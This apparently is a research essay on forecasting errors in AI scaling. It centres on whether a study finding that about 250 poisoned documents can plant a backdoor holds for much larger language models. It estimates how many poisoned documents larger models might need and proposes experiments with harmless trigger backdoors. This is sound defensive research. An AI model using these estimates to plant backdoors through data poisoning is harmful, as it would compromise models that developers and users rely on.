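Several forecasts went wrong because forecasters considered a change in only one quantity when developers were changing several. Steinhardt estimated the gains from larger models while holding the amount of data constant, and later called this an oversight because larger models usually also train on more data. The same mistake can reverse a conclusion about safety. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, the effect of leaked test questions faded when only the data grew, but became stronger when the model grew too.

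A percentage of the training data can also mislead when the number of examples matters more, as it did when researchers used a percentage to describe how much data an attacker could poison. For random labels and machine-generated data, the percentage is the better guide, so a forecaster has to ask which measure matters for each problem.

Forecasters often extend a trend from too narrow a range. The decline in truthfulness among GPT-3 models did not continue in later ones, and performance on several Inverse Scaling Prize tasks fell as models grew but rose again in larger models. The scale used to measure progress also matters. Todd had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%, so early progress on a hard test looked slower than it was.

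Forecasters can easily leave out post-training because developers publish so little about it. Steinhardt estimated that the largest part of an 18-point rise in the MATH score, 8 points, came from fine-tuning a model on its own worked solutions, and only 5 points came from the model's greater size. Post-training can make a model safer or less safe. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to their safety training. But in Lai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning turned a nearly invisible backdoor into a common behavior.

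### Does the 250-document result hold for today's largest models?

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The developers of the strongest commercial models don't publish comparable figures, but Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, has 31 times as many parameters (405 billion) and trained on 58 times as much text (about 15 trillion tokens). Its ratio of 37 tokens per parameter is within the range of the poisoning study, which went up to 40, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pattern continues when size and data grow together to this scale.

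The study's results rule out the number of poisoned documents needed growing faster than about the 0.3 power of the dataset's size. If that limit still holds at 15 trillion tokens, the attack would need at most about 850 documents (250 × 58^0.3). If the number instead grew in proportion to the data, the attack could need as many as about 14,000.

The number of poisoned documents needed is harder to predict for a smaller model trained on a huge dataset. At the current median ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters would train on 52 times as many tokens as the model of that size in the study. The pretraining runs that varied only the amount of data covered a fourfold range, over which the number needed could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 without the researchers noticing. That growth corresponds to an exponent of 0.66, which gives an upper limit of 250 × 52^0.66,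 or about 3,400 documents, for 52 times the data. Both limits assume that the number needed follows a power law far outside the tested range, and extrapolations of this kind have failed before.

Neither calculation accounts for post-training. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, 250 shorter documents produced no working backdoor in models that had been through full post-training.

Hundreds of documents, or perhaps a few thousand for a small model with a very large dataset, could probably still plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining. It is much less certain that the backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot, or that so few documents could plant a more harmful behavior.

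An experiment could settle much of this by varying model size and data separately. The data half would be fairly cheap. Training a 600-million-parameter model at 1,040 tokens per parameter takes about 624 billion tokens, but only about a ninth of the compute of the largest run in the original study. That is 52 times the compute-optimal amount of text for a model of this size, for which the requirement was between 100 and 250 documents. The possible outcomes are far enough apart to distinguish:

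| If the requirement | Documents needed at 624 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 100–250 |
| Grows with the square root of the data | 720–1,800 |
| Grows in proportion to the data | 5,200–13,000 |

Researchers would need runs at perhaps six poison counts between 100 and 13,000, each with several random seeds. Repeating a few of these runs with larger models and the same number of tokens would show how much model size offsets the extra data. Researchers should then put the poisoned models through ordinary post-training and retest them, using at least one behavior more complex than gibberish.

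At the scale of the largest models, a separate run for every poison count would take too much compute. One training run of Llama 3 405B's size takes about 1,800 times the compute used to train the largest poisoned model. But a developer could add harmless backdoors to a run that it already plans to make. It could plant, say, eight random trigger strings, each with its own harmless behavior and its own number of documents, from 50 to 5,000. That one run would show roughly where the threshold lies, much as *HUBBLE* tested many duplication counts in a single model. The behaviors would have to be different enough that learning one didn't help the model learn another, which the developer could check first in smaller runs. The developer should test every trigger before and after post-training, and publish its forecast of the threshold before training begins.
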